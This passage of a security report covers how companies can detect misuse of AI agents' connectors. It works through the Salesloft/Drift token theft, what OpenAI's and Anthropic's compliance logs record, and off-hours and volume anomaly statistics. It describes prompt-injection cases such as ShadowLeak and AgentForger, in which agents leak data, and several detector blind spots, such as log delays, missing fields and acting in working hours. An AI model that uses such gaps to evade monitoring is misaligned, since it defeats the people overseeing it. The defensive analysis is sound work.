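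Such alerts did fire elsewhere. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes two American customers of Darktrace, the security company where Foulger works. At the first, on 17 August, Darktrace's software detected a login through Drift from the DigitalOcean address while the account's user was active somewhere else. A bulk query and a deletion followed. At the second, on 18 August, the intruder went from login to deletion in under a minute. The software recommended disabling the account, but the customer's settings required a person to confirm, and there was hardly time for that. The deletion had helped trigger the recommendation, so even an automatic block would probably have come too late to save the data.

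The deletion is stronger evidence that data was exported than that the intruder meant to hide the export. Cloudflare calls it an attempt to cover tracks, while Foulger says only that it may have been one. Some legitimate programs delete their finished jobs, and the intruder's script may have done so automatically. How strongly a quick deletion suggests theft depends on how often a company's own integrations delete jobs that quickly, and none of these accounts gives a figure. Running and then deleting a bulk job would still be highly suspicious for an integration that had never done either.

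### Who noticed?

Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft, which notified it on 23 August, six days after the bulk export and eleven days after the first login. Three days earlier, on 20 August, Salesloft had announced that it had detected a security issue in Drift that day, and it revoked the connections to Salesforce. In that notice, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect but didn't mention stolen data, and Cloudflare had no indication that it was affected. Cloudflare had started a full investigation by 25 August, and it notified its customers on 2 September.

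Other victims learned of the theft in much the same way. According to the compilation of company statements, Salesforce notified HackerOne, BeyondTrust and Rubrik on 22 August and JFrog on 23 August. Toast discovered the theft on 26 August, and Pantheon learned of it on 28 August. In these statements, no company clearly says that its own monitoring caught the theft in progress, although several sell security products. Elastic, a software company that received no notification, checked its systems after the public disclosure and found that one email account had been exposed through Drift's mail integration.

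Salesloft's notices don't explain what led to the detection on 20 August. Unlike any single victim, Salesforce could compare the integration's traffic across many customers, which may have made the repeated addresses and queries easier to spot. Salesforce also raised the alarm in a later campaign. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that from late October 2025 intruders stole and reused tokens from Gainsight, another business application connected to Salesforce. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites a Salesforce advisory of 20 November that reported unusual activity involving Gainsight's applications. Salesforce then revoked the applications' tokens, about three weeks or more after the campaign began.

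## Which logs record a connector action, and what do they miss?

The intruder in the Salesloft campaign called Salesforce directly, so Salesforce's logs were the victims' main evidence. When an AI agent makes the call, the assistant's provider usually has a second record, which can include the prompt, the trigger, the tool call and the approval. The connected service can log the account, the application, the network address and the object that changed. An investigator needs the provider's log to find out why the agent acted. The service's log is better evidence of what happened to the data, and it can include requests that never passed through the assistant.

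### One email in two logs

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to email a file to Ana, and ChatGPT sends it through a mail connector. A company on the Enterprise plan can download OpenAI's records from the Compliance Logs Platform, which has separate logs for sign-ins, newly linked connectors, connector calls, conversations and workspace agents. Elastic, which makes log-search software, lists the fields in each log. The table compares the fields for an ordinary chat with those typically found in a mail service's audit log. Mail services record different details, so an administrator should send a test email and check what appears.

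| Question | OpenAI's logs | Mail service's log |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account? | ChatGPT user ID and email address | Mailbox that sent the message |
| Which application? | Name and ID of the connector | Application that holds the token |
| From where? | City, time zone and software of the user's device | Network address of OpenAI's server |
| What did the agent do? | Raw input to the connector and its raw response | Message ID, sender and recipient |
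| When? | Time of the request and of the response | Time of sending |
| What did the user ask for? | Text of the conversation, in a separate log | No record |
| Did anyone approve it? | No field listed | No record |

In Elastic's sample record of a connector call, a fictional user in London searches a Slack channel. The record contains her search text, the limit of 20 results, her time zone and the version of ChatGPT on her Mac. It also contains her location, which is useful because the connected service's log has only OpenAI's IP address. If a thief used a stolen ChatGPT session cookie from another country, that log would look normal, but OpenAI's log might show a new city or a different device. The thief could hide the change of city by relaying the traffic through a server in London.

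The two logs don't necessarily share an identifier. An investigator who starts from a suspicious email can search OpenAI's log for its message ID, which will be there if the mail service returned it in the response. The log entry also has a conversation ID, which the investigator can use to find the user's prompt. If the message ID is missing, the investigator has to match entries in the two logs by account, application, recipient and time. That should work for a single email to Ana, but it is unreliable when an agent sends several similar messages within a few seconds.

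Manus, another AI agent provider, puts the same request ID on every event in an agent's turn, which groups the user's message with the resulting tool calls and replies. It also records both when each event happened and when the log received it. An investigator should match the event time against the mail service's log, since the time of receipt includes the logging delay.

After an indirect prompt injection, the user's prompt at the end of this trail may be harmless. OpenAI's log of connector calls has a field for raw output, so it may still contain the hidden instruction in the output of an earlier read action. A company that keeps only the records of write actions, perhaps because read output contains private mail, would lose the best evidence of the injection.

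Comparing the logs can also expose a stolen token. If the mail service's log attributes an email to ChatGPT but OpenAI's log has no matching call, someone may have used the token outside ChatGPT. This check works at any time of day and doesn't depend on the volume of data. But a call can also be missing from OpenAI's log for harmless reasons, such as a delayed log file or incomplete coverage.

### OpenAI's events and delays

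OpenAI's security overview for workspace agents, dated 29 April 2026, describes a log that records when a run is created and when it completes or fails. Each connector call produces one event when the agent requests it and another when it completes, and a further event covers the connector's OAuth credential. The log also records when someone creates, changes or deletes a trigger, and when an agent reads, writes or deletes something in its memory. Memory events could help an investigator trace an attack like ZombieAgent, whose cause lay in an older chat, although Radware demonstrated that attack on ordinary ChatGPT.

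According to Elastic's field list, a run ID connects these events. Other fields show whether a schedule or a webhook (an automatic message from another service) started the run, or contain the user's message if that started it. A detector can therefore treat user-requested runs differently from automatic ones.

Creating a hostile agent should also leave a record. When someone publishes a workspace agent, the log can include its connectors and their approval settings. Elastic's sample event shows a sales agent whose Salesforce connector has approvals set to "never". The log for Zenity's AgentForger test would probably have shown a similar event, followed by the creation of a dozen triggers. Both would have appeared under the victim's name, because the attack ran in the victim's browser. Zenity doesn't report what OpenAI's logs contained, so this is an inference from the log fields.

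Each call's record is less detailed than in an ordinary chat. For workspace agents, Elastic lists the connector, the action's name, its completion status and whether the agent judged that it needed to ask the user first. It doesn't list the call's arguments, so a company might find that an agent sent an email but not who received it. There is also no field for the user's answer, although the log for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has one for whether someone approved or denied a suggested call. OpenAI says its Compliance API also provides a trace of every agent run. The trace may contain the missing arguments, but the overview doesn't describe its contents. The mail service's log could supply the recipient if the company can match the two records.

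OpenAI delivers these events in files that each cover about ten minutes. Its April overview states that 99% of events enter the log less than 30 minutes after they happen. When OpenAI launched the platform, in a December 2025 update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), it promised only "minutes-level latency". The more recent *Compliance API documentation* gives no figure, so the April estimate is still the best available.

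A detector that reads the files may not receive an event until 30 minutes after it happens. The AgentForger agent ran every five minutes, so it could have completed six runs before the first one reached the log. The customer's software adds to the delay because it fetches new files only at intervals. 1% of events may take longer than 30 minutes. If a company's agents produce 10,000 events a day, up to 100 of them could arrive late, and a program that looks for stolen tokens might wrongly treat each late call as missing.

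Events can also arrive more than once. OpenAI guarantees to deliver each event at least once and supplies an event ID so that customers can remove duplicates. A detector that counts actions without removing duplicates would overestimate how much an agent has done.

OpenAI keeps the log files for 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history must download them continuously. According to Cyberhaven, a data security company whose software reads these logs, events from a download gap longer than 30 days cannot be recovered, and files that users upload to a chat remain available for only 48 hours. The 30-day limit is a problem for connectors because the user may have logged in months before the action under investigation. Elastic's fields include a link ID, which identifies a connection between ChatGPT and a service. An investigator could probably use it to find out who authorised the connection,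 but only if the company saved the event from the day of the login.

Access also depends on the customer's plan and on who grants it. OpenAI offers workspace agents on its Business plan but provides the Compliance Platform only for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, so a Business customer can run these agents without this log. On Enterprise and Edu, an administrator can grant access to the log of connector calls, but only an owner can grant access to conversation messages, so a security team may have the call without the prompt. OpenAI also replaced its older system for retrieving conversations and switched it off on 5 June 2026, so monitoring software that still relied on it would have stopped receiving them.

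A company can have these logs without its security software checking them for connector misuse. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, describes detections that use OpenAI's logs to flag logins from malicious addresses, simultaneous logins, changes to the user's browser, administrative changes and high-risk tools. The login checks could catch someone who has taken over a ChatGPT account, but not an indirect prompt injection, where the real user has logged in from the usual place. CrowdStrike doesn't say which uses of a tool it counts as high-risk.

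### Anthropic's records of Claude

Enterprise customers, at least, can now log Claude Cowork centrally, so earlier warnings that they couldn't are out of date. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that the interface companies already used to retrieve Claude chats now includes both products. The extension, which is in beta, covers Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, and Claude Code in the desktop app and on the command line, but not Claude Code on the web or sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.

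Each session record contains the prompts, Claude's responses and the content of its tool calls, including calls through MCP. It also has the user's verified ID and email address, IDs for the session and each message, and timestamps. For the email to Ana, an investigator should find both the request and the call in one record. The announcement doesn't mention network addresses or approval decisions, or say how soon a record becomes available.

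On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, Cowork can also send events to a company's own log server through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting monitoring data. It sends separate events for the user's prompt, the model's response, the result of each tool call and the decision to permit it. A prompt ID connects all activity that followed from one prompt, which helps in reconstructing a run. After an indirect prompt injection, however, the ID would connect a malicious email to the user's harmless request.

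The permission event fills a gap in the table above. If Auto mode's automated check decided on the call, the event shows whether the check allowed or blocked it. The event also shows if the check reached no usable verdict, in which case Cowork denies the call. An investigator can therefore tell automated approvals from other kinds.

By default, current versions of Claude's desktop app send only metadata. They leave out the text of prompts and responses and the arguments of tool calls, so the company can see that Cowork used a tool but not where it sent the data. An administrator can include this content with a setting on each user's device. A good reason to hesitate is that the log server would then hold copies of prompts, file paths and other sensitive material, making it a target for data theft.

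These events are normally sent from the user's computer over its own network connection. An employee with enough control over the computer might be able to block them, whereas Anthropic stores the Compliance API's transcripts on its own servers. The export does include Cowork tasks started from a phone through Dispatch. With content logging turned on, the export might have recorded the instruction that DTEX's monitoring program couldn't read in DTEX's insider test. The export doesn't cover programming sessions in the desktop app's Code tab, even when Dispatch starts them.

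Records are less reliable for Claude Tag, a public beta in which Claude works in a team's Slack channels. Administrators can export a list of its network events, but Anthropic calls the export "best effort" and warns that a request can go through without an entry. Anthropic advises administrators to check the connected service's log as well. Enterprise customers with the Compliance API can read the session transcript, which includes tool calls and their results.

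The warning weakens the check for stolen tokens. If the connected service logged a request that the export lacks, an intruder may have made it, or the export may be incomplete. Anthropic doesn't say how often entries go missing, so nobody outside the company can calculate how suspicious a mismatch is. The transcript is a better source for the comparison, but a Team customer can't retrieve it this way.

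### Activity outside the company's logs

Some connector sessions reach company data from outside the company's AI workspace. An employee may be able to connect a work mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account, and the company's compliance logs would then contain nothing about the agent's actions. The mail service could still record ChatGPT as the application. OpenAI can block such connections when the account uses the company's verified email domain, but the company has to request this restriction, which covers only certain connectors and doesn't disconnect existing ones. A company that relies on it would still need to check the service's list of authorised applications for older connections.

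The logs also have a gap for agents that a company builds itself. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* says that the Compliance API doesn't provide prompts or model responses for the Claude Platform, which developers use to build their own software on Claude. The API does provide administrative events, such as when someone creates an API key, and some events about files and skills. The audit log for OpenAI's equivalent, the API Platform, covers events such as when someone creates or archives a project, and an owner must enable it first. Neither description suggests that a company could reconstruct an email from these logs. To do that, its developers would need to record prompts and tool calls in their own software.

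Data can also leave without a connector action. In ShadowLeak, the mailbox could record only that the agent read the mail, because the web request that carried the data out came from OpenAI's servers. Even when an agent uses a connector, the provider's log covers only what the agent did. Only the connected service can record an outsider's later download of a shared file, or the messages that a new mail filter later affects.

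### Whose name appears on the action?

The account named in a service's log depends on whose connection the agent used. Claude Tag normally acts under its own identity. It posts in Slack as the Claude app, its code changes carry the Claude GitHub App's name and a link to the Slack thread, and in other services it uses an account the company created for it. But if a task uses a member's personal connector, Anthropic says the service records the action under that member's name.

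For OpenAI's workspace agents, the account name in the log can also depend on where someone starts the run. In ChatGPT, the agent can use the connection of the person who runs it. In Slack, it generally uses a shared connection because, according to OpenAI, Slack can't pause the run for each person to log in. Two identical requests from the same employee could therefore appear in a customer database's log under two accounts. A baseline for either account would contain only part of what the agent does for that employee.

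Personal connections cause the opposite problem by mixing the agent's work with the person's own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employee normally sends 40 emails a day by hand and an agent sends two more from the same account. If an attacker makes the agent send ten extra emails, the agent's daily total rises sixfold, from two to 12. But a detector that can't separate the agent's emails from the employee's can only measure the account's total, which rises from 42 to 52, or about 24%, and might just reflect an ordinary busy day.

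The mix also makes an alert harder to interpret. A company that has only the mail service's log might accuse the wrong person, or suspend the employee's whole account when revoking the agent's token would have been enough. If the service records which application made each request, the company can separate ChatGPT's emails from those the employee typed. But it still can't tell which prompt or run an email came from, or which agent sent it if several share an application.

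A separate account for each agent would solve some of these problems. The agent would have its own baseline, its permissions could be narrower than any employee's, and the company could disable the account without locking out an employee. Anthropic makes a similar case for Claude Tag's service accounts, whose actions the connected service logs under an account that the security team already monitors.

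But the service's log would then no longer show who asked for the action. This matters most with a dishonest employee, who could have a shared agent collect the customer list. The customer database's log would show only the agent's name, so the company would have to find the requester in the provider's log. Claude Tag has no log that lists every task and who requested it, so an investigator would have to search its Slack threads or, on the Enterprise plan, its transcripts.

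Logs would be more useful if they recorded both the agent and the person it was working for. OpenAI's log for workspace agents comes close. Elastic's list of the log's fields includes the agent, the type of user or account that delegated the run to it, and the person who initiated the run, when available. But the mail service or customer database may receive only the token, so the company still has to join its log with OpenAI's before it can use them.

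Even a perfect record of who acted wouldn't show whether the action was legitimate. Mitiga describes a dedicated Salesforce user for the Drift chatbot. Having a separate user didn't prevent the Salesloft theft, but it gave investigators fewer log entries to search, so traffic from an unfamiliar address should have been easier to notice.

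## Does activity at unusual hours reveal misuse?

The assistant's log and the connected service's log both record when an action happened, so an off-hours signal (activity at a time of day or week when the account is normally quiet) is easy to calculate. It helps most against people who ignore the account owner's usual hours, such as an intruder with a stolen token. It helps much less against an indirect prompt injection, because the hidden instructions take effect only when the agent runs.

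### An employee who starts working at night

Researchers have long studied activity at unusual hours as a sign of insider threats, which are employees or other trusted people who misuse their access. Companies rarely share detailed logs of their staff's behaviour, so much of this research uses simulated data from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The datasets contain invented logins, emails, web visits and file copies for the staff of a large organisation. In one scenario, a user who has never worked after hours or used removable drives starts doing both, uploads data to wikileaks.org and soon leaves the organisation.

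A survey, *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), identifies this user in release 6.2 of the data as ACM2278. In *ADSAGE*, Garchery and Granitzer (2020) tested a detector on the same release, which has one example of each of five scenarios. Only ACM2278's scenario mentions after-hours work, so a detector that catches the after-hours worker in this release has caught only one simulated user. The other scenarios involve a thumb drive, a supervisor's stolen password, files emailed home from a colleague's computer, and uploads to Dropbox.

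ADSAGE is a neural network that gives each logged event an anomaly score. Garchery and Granitzer report that it works well on logins. But they created abnormal logins for training by replacing the computer in a normal login with one the user had never accessed, leaving the time unchanged. This trains the network to recognise unusual computers, so its success is not evidence that unusual hours help detect misuse.

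The simulation also makes late logins easy to notice. According to the *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, which accompany an earlier release with 1,000 users, each person's start time and length of working day vary only slightly, and most people never log in after hours. The notes describe after-hours logins as "intended to be significant", so a detector that flags them has recovered a pattern the designers built in.

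Glasser and Lindauer, who worked on the data, acknowledged this limit in *Bridging the Gap* (2013). They explained that they had no comparable real data and chose most parameter values ad hoc. They argued that simulated data can confirm that software finds, say, the heaviest users of USB drives, but cannot confirm that heavy users are more likely to be malicious. By the same reasoning, it cannot confirm that people who work late are more likely to be malicious.

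### What real cases and logs add

Slides by Carnegie Mellon University (2006) summarise 116 insider cases, 44 of which involved fraud. In a typical fraud, a current employee in a non-technical job logged in with their own username and password, used only legitimate commands and acted during working hours. These cases are old and only include insiders who were discovered. But an employee who asks an agent to send out the customer list is in a similar position, and an off-hours rule would miss anyone who did this during working hours.

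Researchers differ on how suspicious late activity is. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a proposal for safer password logins, calls it a strong signal of compromise because attackers work at odd hours to avoid detection, or during the day in their own time zone. *A Graph Based Framework for Malicious Insider Threat Detection* (2018) says that after-hours use of removable drives can be either suspicious or work-related, and that large file copies deserve attention at any hour. The two positions are compatible because the argument in *AdaptAuth* applies to an intruder who can choose when to log in, not to an employee using their own account.

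Elastic sells a detector, *Unusual Hour for a User to Logon*, that flags a login at a time that is unusual for that user. Elastic rates the rule's severity as "low" and lists people who work late or travel across time zones as likely sources of false alarms.

Tests on real logs seldom isolate how much the time of activity helps detection. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database* describes a system that monitored about 5,500 users and 5.5 million actions a day, with malicious activity inserted into the real records. These records are a more realistic background than CERT's, but the system used over 100 features, so we could not tell from its overall success how much the hour helped.

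In *Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times*, Price-Williams and Heard (2017) compared models with and without time of day, using four weeks of connections between one computer at Imperial College London and one internet server. They fitted each model to the first two weeks and checked how well it predicted the gaps between connections in the last two. The table gives each model's mismatch, where zero is a perfect fit.

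| Model | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Constant rate of connections | 0.799 |
| Rate varies by time of day and weekday | 0.668 |
| Rate depends on time since the last connection | 0.092 |
| Both of these effects | 0.101 |

The last two rows use the version of the model that performed best. Adding the time of day improved the fit slightly, but allowing for bursts of activity improved it a great deal. Once the model included bursts, adding the time of day made the fit slightly worse.

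This result comes from one pair of machines, and it measures how well the models predict ordinary traffic, not how well they detect attacks. All the connections in the sample fell within normal working hours on weekdays, so one at 3 a.m. would still have been unusual. The result does suggest that, during a normal working day, knowing the hour adds little when predicting when the next action will come.

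For AI agents, the use of off-hours activity as a warning sign is so far mostly a recommendation. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, advise companies to record the typical tools, sequences of calls, data volumes and access times for each user and role, and to raise alerts for after-hours activity. Such alerts are sensible for an agent that works only when its user does, but they would cause false alarms every night for an agent that prepares a nightly report.

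### Modelling the time of day

A detector needs a measure of how unusual a given time is, and ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answer around midnight. The gap between 23:00 and 01:00 comes out as 22 hours instead of two, and their average as noon instead of midnight. The usual solution is to place times on a circle, with the angle θ = 2πt/24 for a time t in hours. The two times then lie at 345 and 15 degrees, which are 30 degrees, or two hours, apart, and their average is midnight. A machine-learning model can take the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs instead of the hour. Garchery and Granitzer transform their time features to reflect this daily cycle.

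An average is still a poor summary of many people's days. *AdaptAuth* suggests using the average start of a user's login window as a baseline. For someone who sends email at about 09:00 and again at about 21:00, the ordinary average is 15:00, when that person may never send anything. A circular density estimate avoids this by keeping the whole shape of the day:

$$\hat f(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\kappa\cos(\theta-\theta_i)}}{2\pi I_0(\kappa)}$$

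Here, θ₁ to θₙ are the times of the account's n past actions. Each action adds a bump centred on its time, and the estimate is the average of the bumps. κ sets how narrow the bumps are, and I₀(κ) is a constant that gives each one an area of one. An email at 23:50 makes 00:10 look more normal, because its bump continues past midnight.

Price-Williams and Heard model the day more simply, as blocks that each have a constant rate of activity, with boundaries estimated from the data. They multiply this daily pattern by a separate number for each day of the week. The model therefore allows a person to be less active on Saturday than on Monday, but activity has to peak at the same hours on both days. This would suit an employee who sometimes works a normal day at the weekend, but not one who catches up on email every Sunday evening.

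A separate profile for weekends, or for every day of the week, solves this problem. Elastic's *Time functions* describes two functions. One models the time of day and ignores the difference between workdays and weekends, and the other models the time of the week. Elastic recommends the time-of-week function for people, whose behaviour varies more from day to day than a machine's.

More detailed profiles need more data. A baseline with one slot for each hour of the day has 24 slots, while one with a slot for each hour of the week has 168. Suppose an account has sent 60 emails, none of them between 02:00 and 03:00. If that hour is given a probability of zero, any email sent then would be infinitely suspicious. A common remedy is to add one imaginary email to each of the 24 slots, which makes the probability for the empty hour 1/84. If misuse is equally likely at any hour, the likelihood ratio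 for an email sent then is (1/24) / (1/84) = 3.5. With 6,000 emails and the same empty hour, the ratio would be 251, so an unusual hour can't support a strong alert when the account's history is short.

A new account's normal hours can also be estimated from similar accounts. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022) applies this idea to real login records from one company. In a hierarchical model, the estimate for a person with little history stays close to the group's pattern and moves towards the person's own as data accumulates. This helps a new employee whose colleagues keep similar hours, but it would make the only night worker in a team look suspicious at first.

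The same study included employees from only one country, to avoid problems with time zones. A company with staff in several countries has to convert each timestamp to the user's local time. Otherwise, an ordinary morning session in San Francisco would look like late afternoon activity if the logs used London time. A profile stored in UTC will also be an hour out after the clocks change.

Travel is harder because the user's local time changes without warning. When a London employee visiting San Francisco sends an email at 4 p.m., it is usually midnight in London. OpenAI's log of connector calls includes the time zone of the user's device, so a detector could correct for the difference. But if a thief abroad has stolen the employee's session cookie, the same correction could make activity during the thief's working day appear to fall within normal office hours. The detector should therefore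 treat an unexpected change of time zone as a separate signal.

### How much an odd hour should count

Suppose an account makes 5% of its legitimate sends outside 08:00–18:00, and misuse is spread evenly over the day. Then 58.3% of misuse (14/24) falls outside those hours, so an off-hours send is about 11.7 times as likely under misuse as under legitimate use (0.583 / 0.05). For a send during working hours, this likelihood ratio is about 0.44 ((10/24) / 0.95), which is only weak evidence against misuse.

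The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Legitimate sends off-hours | Malicious sends off-hours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse is spread evenly over the day | 5% | 58.3% | 11.7 |
| A fifth of misuse is spread evenly and the rest follows the user's hours | 5% | 15.7% | 3.1 |
| Overnight schedules raise the legitimate share to half | 50% | 58.3% | 1.2 |
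| Injected instructions act only when the user is working with the agent | 5% | 5% | 1 |

With overnight schedules, the malicious sends happen at the same times as before, but they no longer stand out. In the last row, the timing of the malicious sends depends on when the user runs the agent. If the user runs it outside office hours 5% of the time, about 5% of the malicious sends will happen then too, so the hour doesn't help distinguish them from legitimate sends.

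Even with the ratio of 11.7, most alerts are false. If one email in 10,000 is malicious, as in the example in the first section, only about one in 860 flagged emails would be malicious.

This signal works best against an intruder with a stolen token. If the account's owner and the intruder both work from 08:00 to 18:00, but in time zones eight hours apart, their working days overlap by two hours. About 80% of the intruder's actions would then fall outside the owner's day, which gives a ratio of 16. Intruders sometimes act when an office is quiet, as with the weekend export in the Drift theft. But an intruder who lives in the owner's time zone, or knows about the rule, can act during the owner's working day and never trigger it.

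Checking for activity at unusual hours would miss most prompt injections that take effect only when the user makes a request. In both Radware's ShadowLeak attack and Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT leaked the data while answering the user's own request. Agent errors also happen during ordinary runs, so their timing is unlikely to distinguish them from normal work.

An injection can act at night if a schedule or an incoming email starts the agent. Zenity's AgentForger agent ran every five minutes, so 168 of its 288 daily runs would have fallen outside 08:00–18:00. Those runs would have stood out for a user with no other scheduled agents, but much less for one who already had several running overnight.

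It is harder to predict when dishonest employees will act. The CERT scenario is plausible, since someone may prefer to steal files after colleagues have gone home, but the fraud cases suggest that employees act during working hours. With an agent, the time of a theft is also a weaker sign of when the employee was working, because the employee can schedule the export for 3 a.m. or order it by phone on the train.

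### Comparing like with like

The overnight schedules caused a problem in the example because the baseline combined automated and human activity. Price-Williams, Heard and Turcotte developed a method for identifying automated events in network data in *Detecting Periodic Subsequences in Cyber Security Data* (2017), and they expect that separating these from human events will improve models of normal behaviour. For agents, a company could compare user-started runs with the user's hours and scheduled runs with their schedule.

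This works well for user-started runs. Once the company removes scheduled sends from the baseline, only 5% of the remaining legitimate sends fall outside 08:00–18:00. If an intruder with a stolen session cookie instructs the agent at random hours, the likelihood ratio for a send outside that window is again 11.7.

A schedule can provide an even sharper comparison. Suppose a nightly job starts at 02:00 and normally finishes within ten minutes, and retries push 1% of its actions outside that window. Misuse spread evenly over the day would fall outside the window 99.3% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for an action outside it would be about 99. An action at 03:17 would therefore stand out, whereas a model based on office hours would barely distinguish it from the 02:00 job.

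The assistant's own platform starts scheduled runs, so a run that its log attributes to the schedule will nearly always be on time. Comparing activity times with the schedule is more useful in the connected service's log. If that log shows ChatGPT's application sending an email at 03:17, when no job was due and nobody was using the agent, an intruder may have used the token directly. The lack of a matching call in OpenAI's log would be more direct evidence, so the schedule is most useful when that log is late or incomplete.

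Separate profiles don't help if the misuse happens inside a legitimate run. Suppose an attacker's email arrives in the evening and the nightly job reads it at 02:03. The agent then sends the stolen data at 02:04, when the company expects it to be active. AgentForger would also have passed this test because it created its own schedules and followed them. The new schedules would have been a better sign of misuse than the hours it ran, but it created them after the victim clicked the link, so probably during the victim's normal day.

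Runs triggered by an event need a third profile. An agent that answers incoming mail runs whenever someone writes to it, which may be at any hour, so the owner's habits are irrelevant. A detector can instead check that each run follows a real message. This would expose runs that no message triggered, but not runs that an attacker triggered by emailing the agent.

All of this depends on knowing the trigger, which OpenAI's log for workspace agents records but a mail service's log normally doesn't. A company with only the mail service's log would have to infer the trigger from the timing. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) describes methods that use timing to separate human from automated connections. However, *Filtering automated polling traffic in NetFlow data*, by Heard, Rubin Delanchy and Lawson, makes clear that regular traffic may come from permitted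 software updates or from malware that contacts its controller at fixed intervals. A company that filters out all regular traffic before it looks for odd hours could therefore filter out an agent like AgentForger.

No AI company appears to have published figures on the hours when its agents act or the share of their runs that are started by a schedule, so how much separate profiles would help in practice is unknown. A company that uses OpenAI's workspace agents could measure both for its own agents, but it would need to save the logs for longer than the 30 days OpenAI keeps them, since 30 days contain only four or five Sundays. Until it does, it can't tell whether its likelihood ratio for an off-hours send is closer to 11.7 or to 1.2.

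## Does an unusual number of actions reveal misuse?

An attacker who acts during the owner's normal hours may still make the agent do more than usual. The extra activity can be a burst within an hour, a slow rise over days or a run at regular intervals, like AgentForger's every five minutes. A large theft can also fit into a few calls and hardly change the number of actions. A detector built for one of these patterns can easily miss the others. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

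### What to count

An account's total number of calls is the easiest measure to collect, but it mostly reflects the tools the agent uses most. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of programming agents, found that three tools made up over 80% of Claude's calls and 95% of Codex's. Agents that work with email and customer records may spread their calls differently, but they probably also read far more often than they delete.

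Suppose an agent makes 200 calls an hour and deletes something about once every 20 hours. Three deletions in one hour would not be noticeable in the total number of calls, which varies by more than that from hour to hour. They would be very unusual compared with a baseline for deletions alone, with a probability of about 0.00002 under the simple model described in the next part.

Sends and deletions need separate baselines because they vary in different ways. Someone tidying a mailbox may have the agent delete 200 messages at once and then none for a month, so an hourly average is a poor measure of normal deletion activity. A better baseline for deletions is how many runs delete anything and how many items each of those runs deletes. Sends are often steadier, although an invitation to a whole department can produce a burst.

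The counts should also be separate for each user, agent and connector. A user's total can reveal misuse spread thinly over several agents, and an agent's own count can reveal an unusual number of emails that would be hard to notice among those the user writes by hand. But a company with 500 agents, four connectors and three types of action would then have 6,000 counters. Each would have less history than the total, and each could raise a false alarm.

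### A burst of sends

Suppose an agent sends four emails an hour on average, and then sends 12 in one hour. The usual starting point for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the mean is μ, the probability of exactly x sends in an hour is:

$$P(X=x)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^x}{x!}$$

With μ = 4, the probability of 12 or more sends in an hour is about 0.0009. An agent that works eight hours a day would reach 12 by chance about once in 137 working days, so an alert at 12 seems likely to cause few false alarms.

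This reasoning depends on the variance, which measures how widely the hourly counts spread around their mean. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so both are 4 here. If the agent's real variance is 12, a negative binomial distribution is a better choice, because it has a second parameter, r, that lets the variance exceed the mean:

$$\text{variance}=\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{r}$$

A mean of 4 and a variance of 12 give r = 2. The probability of 12 or more sends is then about 0.039, roughly 42 times higher than before. The same alert now goes off by chance about once every 26 working hours, or every three working days.

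Agents produce this kind of variation because one request often leads to several actions. Suppose an agent receives an average of one and a third requests an hour and sends exactly three emails for each. If the requests follow a Poisson distribution, the hourly number of emails has a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. Four requests in an hour produce 12 emails, and the probability of at least four requests is about 0.046. A Poisson model of the emails fails because it treats the three emails from one request as independent events.

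A varying workload has a similar effect. An agent may be idle for most of the morning and busy before a deadline. *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (2019) explains the negative binomial as a mixture of Poisson distributions with different rates, which fits such an agent.

No published figures appear to exist for the variance of connector writes, but related data suggest that the Poisson assumption is unsafe. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.1 billion requests to a platform that runs AI models. For most models, requests arrived in bursts, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods. About half of the repeat requests from the same user to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one, and around 80% within ten seconds. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) also describes sudden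 spikes and lulls in requests to language models, and attributes them to the way people use chatbots. These are requests to a model, and many may never lead to a write such as an email, but an agent that works in bursts is likely to write in bursts.

Security data can be even more uneven. *Malware in the Future* (2017) found a variance about 15 times the mean in 366 weeks of cyber events, compared with three times in the example. *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (2026), a physics paper on finding a signal against background noise, simulated data with no signal. Tests designed for Poisson counts, which ignore the extra variance, raised more and more false alarms as that variance grew.

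A company can check its own data by dividing the variance of past hourly counts by their mean. If the result is well above 1, the company needs a higher threshold. In the example, the threshold has to rise from 12 to 23 to bring the false-alarm probability back below 0.0009. But the higher threshold also lets an attacker send more without an alert. In an hour with four legitimate sends, the attacker could add 18, compared with seven under the old threshold.

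Using the wrong model also overstates how strongly an alert indicates an attack. If an attack always adds at least 12 sends, it always triggers an alert at the threshold of 12, so the alert's likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is about 1,090 under the Poisson model and 26 under the more realistic one.

Counting requests or runs instead of emails avoids part of the problem. If the agent normally sends three emails per run, 12 emails from four runs are unremarkable, but 12 from a single run may be worth checking. OpenAI's log for workspace agents includes a run ID, which makes this possible. A mail service's log normally has no run ID, so a detector would have to estimate which emails belong to the same run from how close together they were sent.

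High speed by itself is weak evidence of misuse. Rapid calls are normal in an agent's own account because an agent makes its next request as soon as it has processed the last response. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites a median gap close to zero between requests in agent sessions, compared with two to five seconds when a person is involved. A rapid series of calls from an account that only a person normally uses could, however, reveal that software has taken over.

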